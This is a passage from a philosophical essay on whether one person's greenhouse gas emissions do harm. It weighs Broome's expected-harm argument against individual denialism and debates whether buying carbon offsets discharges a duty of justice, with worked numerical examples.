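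None of these totals includes a separate term for a climate catastrophe that ends civilisation or kills everyone. There is no data from which to estimate the probability of one, but even a small probability could matter. Suppose, for illustration, that every trillion tonnes of CO2 adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of human extinction. One tonne then adds 10⁻¹⁵, which among 8.2 billion people is 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths, or 6% of Bressler's figure. If the chance were 1 in 100, it would be 60%. These percentages leave out everyone who would have lived later, and including them could make this term larger than all the others.

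Animals count in damage estimates only where people lose money or food through them. A cow's suffering in a heatwave adds nothing to the total unless the farmer loses milk. For wild animals, it isn't clear whether warming will cause more suffering or less.

Warming will also change how many people are born, but the models count lives that never begin as neither a loss nor a gain. Philosophers disagree about whether a smaller future population is a loss. If it is, that loss might exceed the rest of the damage. But a smaller population could be a benefit if extra lives in a damaged world are bad.

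### The American government's position

American agencies used the social cost of carbon for years to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations, and in November 2023 the White House budget office allowed them to use income weights for the first time. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, the day before the date on Bressler's paper, and signed an order that day disbanding the group of agencies responsible for the figure and telling the EPA to consider eliminating it from federal permits and regulations. A second order that month revoked the guidance on income weights. In May 2025 the budget office instructed agencies not to put a money value on damage from greenhouse gases unless a statute plainly requires it, so most federal decisions now count that damage as zero.

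## Whether one person's emissions do the harm that the average implies

No model simulates the emissions of one person. Bressler's 2025 estimate uses a pulse of 10 million tonnes of CO2, which the world emits in a little over two hours. Bakshi (2023) notes in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* that PAGE, another integrated assessment model, has used a billion tonnes of carbon, equivalent to about five weeks of the world's CO2 emissions. Dividing the damage by the size of the pulse and multiplying by one person's tonnes assumes that harm shrinks in proportion to emissions, down to those of a lifetime or a single drive.

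In the models, one person's emissions do about as much harm as the average implies. DICE calculates damage from the global temperature and its square, so damage rises smoothly, without jumps. The pulse of extra emissions used in PAGE to estimate the damage per tonne warms the planet by less than two thousandths of a degree. If damage rises with the square of warming, then at about today's temperature the average tonne in that pulse does the same damage as the first, to within 0.1%. But modellers chose the smooth curve, so their results can't show that damage rises smoothly in the real world. Several philosophers think that one person's emissions do no harm at all, a view that Broome calls individual denialism.

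### The Sunday drive

In *It's Not My Fault*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) imagines driving a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. He considers the moral principles that might forbid the drive and finds that none does. The most obvious is that people must not harm others, but he argues that the drive harms nobody, because global warming would be just as bad without it.

Sinnott-Armstrong has to explain why some acts that make no difference still seem wrong. *Don't Join the Joyride* (Skjerve and Lavik, 2019) discusses his example of five people pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside. A sixth person joins in, though the car would have gone over anyway. Sinnott-Armstrong says the sixth person does cause harm, because his act is unusual and he intends the result, whereas a Sunday drive is common and the driver doesn't mean to hurt anyone. Sinnott-Armstrong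 accepts in *It's Not My Fault* that staying at home is morally better and deserves praise, but he denies that anybody is obliged to do it.

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (2018) defends the same conclusion against newer objections. They accept that marginal harm matters and average shares don't, but they argue that climate harm is emergent, meaning that it is a property of the whole but not of any part. Their example is oil, which feels slimy even though no single molecule causes a small part of that sensation. In a passage that Vance (2025) quotes, they add that plucking one hair makes no difference to whether a person is bald.

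Hiller's 25-mile drive emits 14.1 kg of CO2-equivalent, which warms the planet by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ °C. If a change that small affects everyone too little to notice, perhaps it harms no one.

Cullity answers that deaths don't increase by unnoticeable amounts. He asks the reader to imagine a world that warms by 2 °C, then to add a billionth of a degree at a time until the warming reaches 5 °C. If none of those three billion steps harmed anybody, the hotter world would contain no more harm than the cooler one. Some steps must therefore do harm, even if most don't.

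The comparison with baldness fails for the same reason. "Bald" is a vague word, so a man can go bald without any single hair making the difference, but a death toll is a whole number and can't go from zero to a thousand without somebody being the first to die. The comparison with oil also fails. Skjerve and Lavik describe one person lighting a stove in a tent while another seals the vents, killing the sleeper inside with carbon monoxide. Neither act alone would have done half the harm, because the danger comes from combining them. Climate harm depends instead on how much gas people emit, and one person's gas has the same effect as anyone else's.

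Vagueness may still matter for other losses. Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that some collective problems have no threshold because they involve parity, where two outcomes are comparable but neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. A landscape that slowly dries out might be an example, but deaths are not.

### Broome's reply

Broome responded to the denialists in *Against Denialism* (2019). Bakshi quotes the argument at length and breaks it into formal steps, which reduce to five premises and a conclusion:

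1. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny disturbance today leads to entirely different weather within a few decades.
2. Every emission is a disturbance of this kind. A Sunday drive changes where typhoons form and who is exposed to cholera, so some people die who would have lived, and others live who would have died.
3. Nobody can know whether the actual result of the drive will be good or bad.
4. When people can't know the result of an act, they should judge it by its expected value.
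5. On average, more greenhouse gas means more damage.
6. Therefore the drive does expected harm, whatever its actual result.

Chaos is a reason to reject the claim that the drive changes nothing, and Broome puts the probability of no effect at "literally zero". But he also thinks the drive is about as likely to do good as harm, so the argument relies on its fifth premise, not on chaos, to show that the drive does harm on average.

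The drive is only very slightly more likely to do harm than good. Suppose that it rearranges the weather so that either 1,000 more people die or 1,000 fewer. Bressler's 2025 figure implies that the drive's 14.1 kg of emissions cause about two millionths of a death in expectation. For the expected harm to match that, the chance of 1,000 more deaths would have to be 50.0000001%.

The evidence for such a tilt comes from climate, which is weather averaged over a long period, because no observation of weather could detect it. Broome points out in his 2023 essay that nobody will be able to tell, even with hindsight, what one tonne did to the weather, but that repeated simulations show that lower emissions mean lower average temperatures.

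The first premise is the least certain. Cullity cites experts who think that small disturbances normally don't grow into changes in large storms, though sometimes they can. The expected harm doesn't depend on who is right. Without chaos, most emissions would change nothing and a few would trigger a disaster, but an emitter still couldn't know which hers would do. In 2016, Broome had already argued against the philosopher Elizabeth Cripps, without relying on chaos, that the harm from cumulative emissions is roughly proportional to their quantity.

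If we can't know the actual effects of one person's emissions, that is also a problem for denialists, who claim that individuals cause no climate harm. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *How would we know if we made a climate difference?*, asks what grounds they have for this claim. A driver who claims her trip had no effect would have to know how the next century would have gone without it.

### Smooth damage and sudden steps

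There is a better argument for scaling down than the smoothness of the models. A pulse of N tonnes consists of N additions of one tonne, so their effects must add up to the effect of the pulse. If D(x) is the damage when humanity emits x tonnes in total, then

D(x + N) − D(x) = Σₖ [D(x + k) − D(x + k − 1)]

where k runs from 1 to N. Dividing by N gives the average damage of a single tonne, whatever the shape of the curve. One tonne may do nothing and another may do a great deal. Someone who thinks that her tonne is equally likely to be any of the N should expect the average. That is a fair description of everybody's position, since nobody can predict humanity's eventual total to within 10 million tonnes.

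Suppose, using invented numbers, that every 10 million tonnes of CO2 kill 1,000 people, and that one person emits 1,000 tonnes in her lifetime. If deaths rise smoothly with emissions, each tonne slightly raises many people's risk of dying. These increases add up to 0.0001 expected deaths per tonne, so her lifetime emissions cause 0.1 expected deaths.

Now suppose that the damage comes in steps. Each time total emissions pass a multiple of 10 million tonnes, a storm kills 1,000 people, and emissions in between do no harm. Her 1,000 tonnes have a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying the total past a multiple, so her expected toll is again 0.1 deaths, even though nearly everyone who emits that much causes none.

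The two cases differ once people know roughly where the next step is. If the total without her emissions will certainly fall within the last million tonnes before a step, with every point equally likely, the chance that her emissions push it over the step rises to 1 in 1,000. If the total will certainly stop far short of the next step, the chance is zero.

| | Her chance of killing someone | Number killed if she does | Expected deaths |
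|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth damage | about 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Steps, position unknown | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Steps, total ends in the last million tonnes before one | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Steps, total ends far short of the next one | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

Real climate damage has many thresholds in different places, such as the sea level that floods a particular island or the temperature that ruins a particular crop. Nobody knows where most of them are, so the second row is a better model of an emitter's position than the last two. This uncertainty also limits what follows from the principle Budolfson defends in *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, that people aren't required to do something if they know it would be both costly and futile. The principle doesn't cover a driver who knows only that staying at home will probably make no difference.

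Another objection is that someone else's emissions would cross the threshold a moment later anyway. But if temperatures eventually peak, the harm depends on how high the peak is, not on who was emitting when the threshold was crossed, and each person's emissions raise the peak slightly. Cullity adds that even if temperatures never peak, emissions still raise the average temperature over a century, and some small increases in that average must cause extra harm. The philosopher Benjamin Hale argues that holding back emissions for ten years only postpones the same harm. *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?* replies that delay has some value because slower warming gives people more time to adapt.

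A simulation can also miss steps that are very rare and very large. Suppose that a single step somewhere within a span of 2,000 billion tonnes would kill a billion people, and that the final total is equally likely to be anywhere in that span. An extra 10 million tonnes would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of crossing the step, and would therefore cause 5,000 expected deaths. This is more than three times the 1,370 that Bressler reports for a pulse of that size. But if a modeller compared 10,000 pairs of runs, there would be a 95% chance that no pulse crossed the step, and the results would then include no deaths from it. The estimate of deaths per tonne would be far too low, even though dividing by the size of the pulse is correct.

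All of this concerns the effect of a tonne that one person adds to the world's total. Someone who cuts her own emissions by a tonne may not lower the total by a whole tonne, because buying less petrol makes fuel slightly cheaper for everybody else, who may then burn more. If other drivers burned an extra half litre for every litre she saved, her cut would prevent only half the harm.

### Hiller's principle and the problem of breathing

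Getting from expected harm to wrongness requires a moral principle. Hiller's is that an act is prima facie wrong (wrong unless something outweighs it) if it has more expected harm than an easily available alternative. He illustrates a closely related principle with an imagined case in which every Sunday drive generates a random number between 1 and 100,000, and somebody's life is ruined if it matches a number chosen in advance. Most people would at least hesitate to drive in that case.

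The odds in this example come from Nolt's estimate. Using Bressler's 2025 figure, the drive has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of killing someone. At the 4 to 12 hours of life lost per tonne from Broome's and Bressler's estimates, the drive takes a total of 3 to 10 minutes from other people's lives, rather than an afternoon. It is still prima facie wrong, but a driver who badly needs to get out of the house has a better excuse if the loss is a few minutes.

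Bakshi objects that reasoning of this kind would make far too many acts wrong. People exhale about a kilogram of CO2 a day, and up to eight times as much while exercising as while sitting still. He argues that if every emission with expected harm is wrong, people ought to give up playing the clarinet and skip a breath whenever they can do so without discomfort.

The usual answer is that breathing returns carbon that plants recently took from the air, so it adds almost nothing to the total. Bakshi thinks Broome can't use this answer, because Broome considers only the expected harm of an emission and ignores the other facts about it. But the expected harm depends on those facts, including where the carbon came from. Burning petrol adds carbon that had been underground for millions of years. The carbon in a breath came from food, and if nobody had eaten it, most of that carbon would have returned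 to the air as the food rotted. Growing and transporting the food does use fossil fuel, but taking one breath fewer wouldn't reduce the amount used.

Even if the carbon in human breath were fossil carbon, the harm would be tiny. At 4 hours of life lost per tonne, a day's breathing would take 14 seconds from other people's lives. At 20,000 breaths a day, one breath would take less than a thousandth of a second, and the slightest discomfort would outweigh that loss.

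Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a harder objection, that a ban on every small harm would also rule out cooked food and warm water, which often require burning fossil fuel. Skjerve and Lavik reply that harm gives people a reason against an act, which the act's benefits can outweigh. Pinching a stranger's finger for no reason is wrong even though the pain lasts only a second. A hot meal is a good reason for emitting a little CO2, and fun is a weaker one, particularly when a walk would do. This reply answers the objection by giving up any general rule that forbids acts with expected harm. Each act's harms must instead be weighed against its benefits, and the result depends on the estimated harm per tonne.

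Bakshi's next objection is that Broome's argument condemns staying at home as well. Whatever a person does instead of driving also disturbs the air, changes the weather and may kill someone. That is true, but expected harm is a difference between two options. The unpredictable effects of driving and of staying at home are equally likely to be better or worse, so they cancel out in the comparison. The extra 14.1 kg doesn't. (Bakshi also sees a conflict between the argument from chaos and Broome's defence of offsetting.)

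Bakshi's strongest objection concerns the social cost of carbon, which Broome uses to measure the expected harm of the drive. Its value comes from large pulses of emissions, and a denialist can accept that a billion tonnes do harm while denying that a few kilograms do. Bakshi says it begs the question to assume that the few kilograms do harm too. He also accuses Broome of treating responsibility as a pie with a fixed number of slices. That complaint would be fair against Nolt's average share, but a marginal estimate doesn't divide up blame. Bakshi is right that the inference from a large pulse to one person's emissions needs an argument, and that the social cost of carbon doesn't contain one. But the sum over single tonnes supplies that argument, as long as people don't know where the steps in harm are.

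### Risks too small to count

The harm looks trivial again when it is spread over everyone alive. Bressler's 2025 figure of 0.17 deaths caused by an average American works out to a risk of about 1 in 50 billion for each person on Earth. People ignore much larger risks every day, and Bakshi cites the philosopher Monton, who argues that it is irrational to take very small probabilities into account.

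*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) describes problems with ignoring every possibility whose probability is below some threshold. One is that the verdict depends on how someone describes the situation. The risk that the American's emissions pose to any particular person is small enough to ignore, but the chance that they kill someone is roughly 1 in 6, which no sensible threshold would exclude. A person who follows the rule is also indifferent between two risks below the threshold, even if one is much smaller, and between a tiny risk of one death and the same risk of a million deaths.

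Tiny risks to billions of people can add up to a real chance of one death, like the traces of poison in Kawall's example, and whoever dies loses as much as any other victim. If an emission only made everyone's summer unnoticeably less pleasant, it would be much less clear that the total mattered.

A single drive may be negligible in the everyday sense of being too small to worry about. But an average American's CO2 emissions in a year equal those of nearly a thousand such drives, so someone who ignores every amount that small will ignore the whole year's emissions.

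### What emitters do together

Cullity agrees that individuals do expected harm and tries to estimate a lower bound for it. He starts from estimates of 150,000 climate deaths in 2000 and 300,000 in 2010, and extends the trend to 540,000 a year at 1.8 °C of warming. He assumes this continues for a thousand years and takes one two-billionth of the total. The result is a quarter of a death per lifetime, plus 290 cases in which someone needs emergency aid or has their livelihood badly damaged. This is hardly a lower bound, because it depends heavily on the thousand-year assumption. If people adapt after two centuries, the quarter of a death becomes a twentieth.

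Cullity doubts that even an expected harm of a quarter of a death settles what an individual must do, because responsibility matters too. Loud noise makes aggressive people more likely to attack someone, so every noisy person does some expected harm, but the attacker bears most of the responsibility. He argues that an emitter likewise adds very little to a known threat that governments could remove and people can prepare for, and that poverty makes the victims far more vulnerable than they need be. He concludes that the argument from individual expected harm is inconclusive. Using some of these points to discount estimates like Bressler's main one would count them twice, because that estimate already assumes that rising incomes will protect people.

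Other philosophers infer that individuals should support new laws and needn't change their own habits. The London smog of 1952 killed about 12,000 people. On this view, the victims had a complaint against the legislators who failed to control coal smoke, not against each household with a fire. Cullity accepts that people have reason to take part in political action, but he thinks they also have reason to join others who are already reducing the harm.

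His example is the people who buy carbon offsets. If 400,000 people each pay $500 a year for forty years, they spend $8 billion and, by his figures, prevent 100,000 expected deaths. That is plainly worthwhile, so each well-off person needs a better excuse for not joining in than that their part is only a tiny fraction. When twenty people can rescue someone from a burning building only by working together, none of them may offer only a twentieth of the effort that a lone rescuer would be obliged to make.

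This argument has one clear advantage over Broome's, because it doesn't need to scale a pulse down to one person. At Cullity's figure of 16 tonnes per person a year, 400,000 people emit about 500 million tonnes of CO2 in their lifetimes, fifty times Bressler's pulse. A denialist who trusts the models for large amounts has to accept that the group makes a difference.

The rescue is a weaker comparison than it looks, though, because each rescuer's effort is useless without the others, while one person's offsets remove or prevent the same number of tonnes whether or not anyone else buys them. Cullity says that if he were the only person in the world buying offsets, there would be no compelling case that he had to pay. But his $500 would have the same expected benefit either way, so it is odd that he should have to pay it because 400,000 strangers are also paying.

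## Broome's argument that offsetting discharges the duty not to harm

Broome argues that emitting greenhouse gas wrongs the people it harms, and that an emitter who cancels her emissions by buying offsets avoids this wrong, whether or not anyone else does the same.

### Justice and goodness

For Broome, a duty of goodness is a duty to make the world better, and nobody in particular can demand that you perform it. You owe a duty of justice to particular people, who have a right to it. The eighteenth-century philosopher William Godwin denied this difference, though few people agree with him. He thought that if your neighbour could make better use of your horse, she had a right to it, and you wronged her by keeping it.

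An act can be unjust even if it would do more good than harm. A surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and sharing out her organs. Four more people would be alive afterwards, yet the killing would be wrong. Broome infers that people have a duty not to harm others even for the sake of a greater good. The duty has exceptions, such as self-defence and deserved punishment, and he admits he can't say exactly what its limits are.

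The duty of goodness, or improving the world, gives an individual little reason to deal with her own emissions. By Broome's figures, a few hundred dollars a year would offset them and give other people a day or two of extra life, while the same money could cure someone of tuberculosis and add years or decades to that person's life. If she only wants to improve the world, she should keep emitting and give the money to a tuberculosis charity. The governments of large countries can afford to treat tuberculosis and cut emissions, so they have a duty of goodness to do both. An individual's duty to deal with her own emissions has to come from justice.

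### Who can complain

A duty of justice must be owed to someone, and the non-identity problem may rule out most of the people it could be owed to. Broome imagines Sarah, who lives 150 years from now and has a poor life because the present generation let climate change go unchecked. If that generation had cut its emissions, even couples who still met would have conceived at different moments, with a different sperm or egg, and Sarah would never have existed. Nobody could fulfil a duty to give her a better life by cutting emissions, because the cuts would prevent her from existing. Broome concludes that the present generation does her no injustice, though it seriously violates its duty of goodness.

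He thinks this gives an individual little excuse, because one person's emissions cuts would change the identity of "probably not very many" people in the next few generations. The rest of her victims would have existed anyway and can complain.

That claim conflicts with Broome's later view of the weather. If a single Sunday drive leads to entirely different weather around the world within a few decades, it also changes when couples conceive. Nearly everyone born after that would owe their existence to the drive, and could no more complain about it than Sarah can about her ancestors. Stefánsson, in *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, answers that many possible victims are already alive. This preserves the duty, but only toward some of the victims. In Bressler's main 2025 estimate, half of the deaths from a tonne of CO2 come after about 2125, and nearly all of those victims have yet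 to be born.

### Seven features of the harm

Not every harm is an injustice, and Broome has no general test for telling which ones are. He lists seven features of the harm from a rich person's emissions instead:

1. It results from something she does, such as driving, and not from a failure to help.
2. It is serious.
3. It is no accident. She knows about the greenhouse effect, although she doesn't intend the harm.
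4. She doesn't compensate the victims.
5. She emits for her own benefit.
6. The victims don't harm her to the same extent in return. Drivers in a traffic jam delay one another equally, whereas the rich mostly harm the poor and future generations.
7. She could easily avoid doing it.

Broome thinks that the seven features together make the harm clearly an injustice. The fifth and sixth limit the charge of injustice to people who are well off and reasonably selfish. Lawford-Smith (2016), in *Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All-Things-Considered?*, points out that Broome's book explicitly exempts an altruist who devotes all her resources to doing good, since such a person has a good case for not offsetting at all.

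Cripps (2016), in *On Climate Matters*, disputes the second feature. Six months of life spread over 8.2 billion people comes to about two thousandths of a second each. Broome argues in his book that such amounts must add up, because people are already suffering seriously from the combined emissions of billions of others. Cripps answers that this adds up the harm all emitters do to one victim, whereas the charge against an individual depends on the total harm she does to all her victims. Even if that total is large, it doesn't show that she seriously harms any one of them.

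She is right about that passage, but the loss isn't spread evenly. On Bressler's estimate, an average American's lifetime emissions have roughly a 1 in 6 chance of killing somebody, which is serious. Cripps also doubts that anyone can divide the total harm among emitters. Broome answered this objection in 2016 by arguing that harm is roughly proportional to cumulative emissions.

The seventh feature, that people can easily reduce their emissions to zero, depends on offsets. Nobody in a modern economy can stop causing emissions, so Broome can call this easy only because he thinks that offsets work and cost about $10 a tonne. If he were wrong about either, emitters would have a partial excuse. Baras, in *Carbon Offsetting*, rejects the claim that offsetting is as good as not emitting, and concludes that people must reduce their emissions as best they can but cannot have a duty to reach zero.

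### Preventing harm instead of paying for it

The obvious remedy for an uncompensated harm is compensation, which looks very cheap. Broome cites William Nordhaus's calculation that $7.40, invested at 5.5% a year, would pay for the harm from a tonne of CO2. Most of the money would come from compound interest. After a hundred years at that rate, $7.40 grows to about $1,560, but at 2% it grows to only $54.

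Broome rejects compensation for other reasons. The victims are a large part of the world's population over a long period, and an emitter could not find and pay each of them. An international scheme could pay whole populations, but that would only be a substitute for paying the people she harmed. She also wouldn't know how much she owed, because the harm per tonne is so uncertain. Tonnes are much easier to count than harm, so Broome advises her to offset her emissions so that they do no harm in the first place.

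Offsetting is supposed to ensure that a person's emissions do no harm. The climate responds only to the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, so it doesn't matter that the molecules an offset removes or keeps out aren't the ones she emitted. Greenpeace objected that once a tonne of CO2 is in the air, no offset can stop it changing the climate. Broome replies that the emission and the offset together don't change the climate, so she doesn't change it either, and if she does no harm, she does no injustice. He writes in *Climate Matters*, "If you successfully offset all your emissions, you do no harm by emissions."

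This also explains why Broome thinks she may not emit and give the money to a better cause instead of offsetting. Like the surgeon, she would be harming some people to help others. He recommends political action to solve climate change and doesn't claim that private offsets will solve it.

How well the argument works depends on why the emissions were wrong. Elson (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, contrasts two explanations. The first treats the atmosphere like a bucket, and each person must keep her contribution below a limit even if her own addition harms nobody. Offsetting easily meets this requirement, because someone who adds a tonne and removes one has made no net contribution. But it is hard to see why a harmless addition would be wrong. The second explanation is that emissions are wrong because they cause expected harm. This is a much better reason not to emit, but it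 also leads to the main objection to offsetting.

### A flight, an offset and two towns

Elson flew from London to Montreal and back in 2024. An online calculator estimated his share of the emissions at 2.09 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. He could pay the calculator's provider £14.61 to offset them, typically by distributing efficient cooking stoves, or £59.40 to offset them by planting trees in Britain.

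Suppose a passenger takes the same trip in 2027 and pays for stoves that prevent 2.09 tonnes of emissions in 2028. At Bressler's 2025 rate, the flight alone causes about 0.0003 expected deaths, equivalent to a 1 in 35,000 chance of killing ten people. The table shows one way the flight might kill ten people. The storms in it are invented, and Elson uses similar tables with tornadoes.

| | Storm in 2045 | Storm in 2060 | Total deaths |
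|---|---|---|---|
| She stays at home | none | kills ten people in town B | 10 |
| She flies and buys no offset | kills ten people in town A | kills ten people in town B | 20 |
| She flies and offsets a year later | kills ten people in town A | none | 10 |

The offset brings the total back to ten, but the ten people in town A would have lived if she had stayed at home.

Broome says that an emitter owes it to each person not to harm them. Stefánsson objects that the emitter can't meet this duty to people in one town by saving people in another, just as a surgeon can't justify killing a visitor by saving patients. Broome rejects compensation partly because it wouldn't reach the people harmed, and offsetting has the same defect.

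Offsetting emissions in advance doesn't ensure that they harm nobody. Stefánsson imagines a baby who offsets a lifetime's emissions and goes for a drive twenty years later. The drive may still cause a storm that kills somebody. He allows an exception for someone who, just before going for a drive, pays a neighbour to cancel an identical one. The two cars would have released the same gas in the same place at the same time, so the offset may prevent the very harm that the drive would have caused, though hardly any real offset works this way.

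Bakshi reaches a similar conclusion from Broome's argument that the weather is chaotic. If driving a car changes who dies decades later, a later offset won't undo that change, and planting trees for the offset disturbs the air as well. Bakshi thinks an offset would work only if it instantly removed the exact molecules the car emitted, which is impossible.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggested to Bakshi that offsetting might still lower the expected harm of a person's life, and might bring benefits that wouldn't otherwise have occurred. Bakshi answers that the same is true of emitting. This holds for the accidental benefits but not for the expected harm, because emitting a tonne raises it and removing a tonne lowers it. Someone who flies and offsets can therefore cause about the same expected harm as someone who does neither.

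Broome's claim that a successful offsetter harms no one is false if the weather is chaotic. He can still make the weaker claim that she adds nothing to expected harm. According to Elson, Broome has given up the 2012 version and now holds a view closer to Elson's own.

### Whether it is enough to impose no extra risk

The weaker claim may be enough for justice. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, going for a walk also changes who dies in later storms, and nobody thinks that walkers wrong the victims. Broome put this argument to Stefánsson, who replied that there is much better evidence for the risk from emissions than for the risk from walking. That is true of the rise in average harm, but an offset cancels that rise. Only the change in who is harmed remains, and the evidence for that is no better for a flight than for a walk.

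Stefánsson also cites an argument by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that almost anything a person does will harm somebody in the very long run. He takes it to support his conclusion, since offsetters can't satisfy a duty that nobody can satisfy. It seems better to conclude that justice can't require people never to change who gets hurt. Baras makes this point about the common comparison between offsetting and robbing one person while preventing the robbery of another. The robber could have robbed nobody, but if small disturbances change the weather, even someone who emitted nothing and only removed gas would harm some people and spare others.

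In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity (2022) defend offsetting by comparing an offsetter to someone who shakes a bag of balls before a draw that will decide who suffers some unavoidable harm. Shaking the bag almost certainly changes who is harmed, but it doesn't raise anyone's risk. Stefánsson and Willners reply that offsetting is more like drawing from two bags, each with a ball for everyone in the world. A draw from one picks a person to harm, and a draw from the other picks a person to benefit. They think there is strong moral reason not to draw from both.

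Elson accepts the analogy of the two bags but rejects the conclusion drawn from it, because everyone has a ball in both bags and nobody can know whose will be drawn. Each person could therefore reasonably agree beforehand to a draw from each bag, though not to a draw from the harm bag alone for the sake of someone else's holiday. The people of town A could rightly object if the passenger knew that her flight would kill them, but she doesn't know that.

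Her emissions also don't disturb a natural distribution of storms, because everybody's emissions are already changing where storms strike. Elson compares this to a teacher who learns that one of the air conditioners above his students will explode, but doesn't know which one. If the students are already playing musical chairs, he wrongs nobody by letting the music run for another thirty seconds, although that changes who gets hurt.

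If changing the victims is unjust in itself, the objection also condemns ordinary ways of cutting or delaying emissions. A bicycle factory emits CO2 before any of its customers leaves a car at home, so its emissions harm different people from those the later savings protect. An academic who skips a conference this year to attend one next year also changes the victims by delaying her emissions.

This defence seems right. Stefánsson also replies that even if offsetting is permissible, the passenger has a stronger reason to give the money to a malaria charity. He thinks her reason to offset is weak because, without the offset, she imposes only a tiny risk on each person. But he assumes for the sake of argument that such risks are enough to make a pleasure trip unjust, and they matter just as much when she decides whether to cancel them. How much more good the charity would do is a separate matter.

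He has a better answer to the idea that people should fix what they break. If you break Abel's window, you owe the repair to Abel, and mending Beatrice's bicycle doesn't meet that duty. The atmosphere belongs to nobody and can't suffer, so an emitter owes it nothing. If she has a duty of justice to offset, it must be because offsetting keeps other people's risk from rising.

### The year in between

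An offset avoids raising anyone's risk only if it works at once. The passenger's gas is in the air for a year before the stoves make up for it, so people living in the near future bear slightly more risk than if she had stayed at home. Elson concedes that this could be unjust by his own standard.

At Broome's figure of 4 hours of life lost per tonne, the flight without an offset shortens other people's lives by about 8 hours in total. If that harm is spread evenly over 170 years, each year of delay in offsetting leaves about 3 minutes of expected harm. Almost any decent reason for the trip would outweigh the harm from a one-year delay.

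Slower offsets leave more of the harm in place. If trees absorb the 2.09 tonnes evenly over a century, the average delay is fifty years, and about two and a half hours of harm remain. About as much remains if someone waits fifty years and then pays for a prompt offset. Barry and Cullity judge a whole lifetime's emissions together. Stefánsson objects that a person who drives when young and offsets at the end of her life has put others at extra risk for all the years in between.

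She can make up the total by buying more offsets, about 40% more for the trees on these assumptions. But the people who bear the extra risk live earlier than those who benefit, so buying more doesn't make the risks equal. Stefánsson compares this to Barry and Cullity's example of someone who pours a toxin into one river and removes the same amount from another. The total risk of cancer stays the same, but the people who drink from the first river have a complaint.

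Baras reports that Lufthansa has sold immediate reductions for €770 a tonne and reductions made ten years later for €20 a tonne. The ten-year delay leaves about 6% of the harm, which another €1.25 spent on late reductions would offset. The rest of the price difference buys only fairness to the people who live during those ten years.

### Removing gas and paying others not to emit

Barry and Cullity distinguish removing gas from the air, which they call sequestering, from preventing someone else's emissions, which they call forestalling. The kind of offsetting they defend is sequestering. Broome accepts both but recommends prevention as more practical, because the carbon a tree removes returns to the air when the tree dies, so someone would have to keep replanting the forest forever.

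Preventing a tonne of emissions has the same effect on everyone's risk as removing a tonne at the same time, but Baras thinks the two can differ morally. If you pour a toxin into a reservoir and then extract the same amount, he thinks you would owe no compensation to people who fall ill from what others have poured in. If you instead leave your toxin in the water and pay another polluter not to add his, Baras thinks you would owe the victims something. The other polluter already had a duty not to pollute, so his restraint counts less in your favour.

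This is a good objection to paying a rich town for a wind farm it ought to build itself, or paying a government to protect a forest it ought to protect anyway. It has much less force against the stoves. By Broome's sixth and seventh features, a family that cooks on firewood because it is poor is doing nothing unjust, so the passenger isn't paying it to do its duty.

Cripps asks what counts as preventing harm. Suppose you want to hold loud parties on Fridays without adding to the total disturbance your neighbour suffers. You could pay the students on his other side to cancel their Saturday parties, or soundproof your walls. If paying the students is acceptable, soundproofing seems at least as good. Similarly, if an emitter may pay for other people's wind farms, she could presumably also fund research into clean technology, persuade others to emit less, or pay to protect people from the effects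 of warming. By this reasoning, somebody whose talk persuades twenty commuters to cycle could then fly to the south of France without breaching the duty not to harm.

Broome could accept donations to research and persuasion as offsets, provided that they keep enough tonnes of greenhouse gas out of the air. Their effects are less certain than those of stoves, so a careful emitter would have to aim to prevent many more tonnes than she emits. Donations to protection are different because a sea wall, for example, leaves the gas in the air and shields only the people behind it, so everyone else still bears the added risk.

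It may still be the best that some people can do. Cripps mentions elderly people whose early emissions are already contributing to the harm. An offset bought now cannot prevent harm those emissions have already done, but money for flood defences or medical care could help people suffering from climate change today.

### Other reasons to emit less

Baras rejects what he calls moral equivalence, the claim that emitting and offsetting is as good as not emitting. He argues that the net result is never quite the same, and that the net result isn't the only thing that matters.

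Delay is one reason the results differ, and permanence is another. Fossil carbon would have stayed underground for perhaps 100 million years or more, whereas a tree typically releases its carbon within about a century. Baras points out that stoves have the same problem, because they work by leaving wood unburned. How much permanence matters depends on how long the harm lasts. If the harm from a tonne ends after 170 years because people adapt, a tree that holds a tonne for a century prevents about 60% of it, but if the harm continues for thousands of years, the tree prevents only a small part.

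Emitters also tend to count too few tonnes. Building aircraft and airports causes emissions, and a professor who flies to conferences may encourage her students to do the same. Baras agrees that buying extra offsets could solve all these problems in principle, though it is hard to know how many to buy.

His second objection starts with risk. Someone who stays at home knows that she has added no gas by flying, while someone who flies and offsets only expects to have added none. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when people don't know how much risk others would accept, fairness requires them to give extra weight to bad outcomes. On this view, an offset that is expected to balance a flight exactly would be too small, but once again the emitter could buy more.

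Baras's last objection is about personal involvement, and buying more offsets can't answer it. Suppose many people are poisoning a reservoir. You can add some toxin and take the same amount out again, or you can leave the water alone. Baras thinks leaving it alone is clearly better, because if you add toxin, you take part in a harmful scheme.

The example is persuasive partly because adding the toxin has no point. If you had a good reason to add it and were certain to remove it before anyone drank, it is much less clear that you would have done wrong. Baras himself accepts that emitting and offsetting is better than not emitting if it leaves significantly less gas in the air. So involvement is at most a minor consideration, a reason to prefer the train when the choice is otherwise close.

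None of this shows that an injustice remains after a complete and prompt offset. Baras thinks people should offset the emissions they can't avoid, but also that they have a duty to cut their emissions substantially without relying on offsets.

### When duties of justice compete

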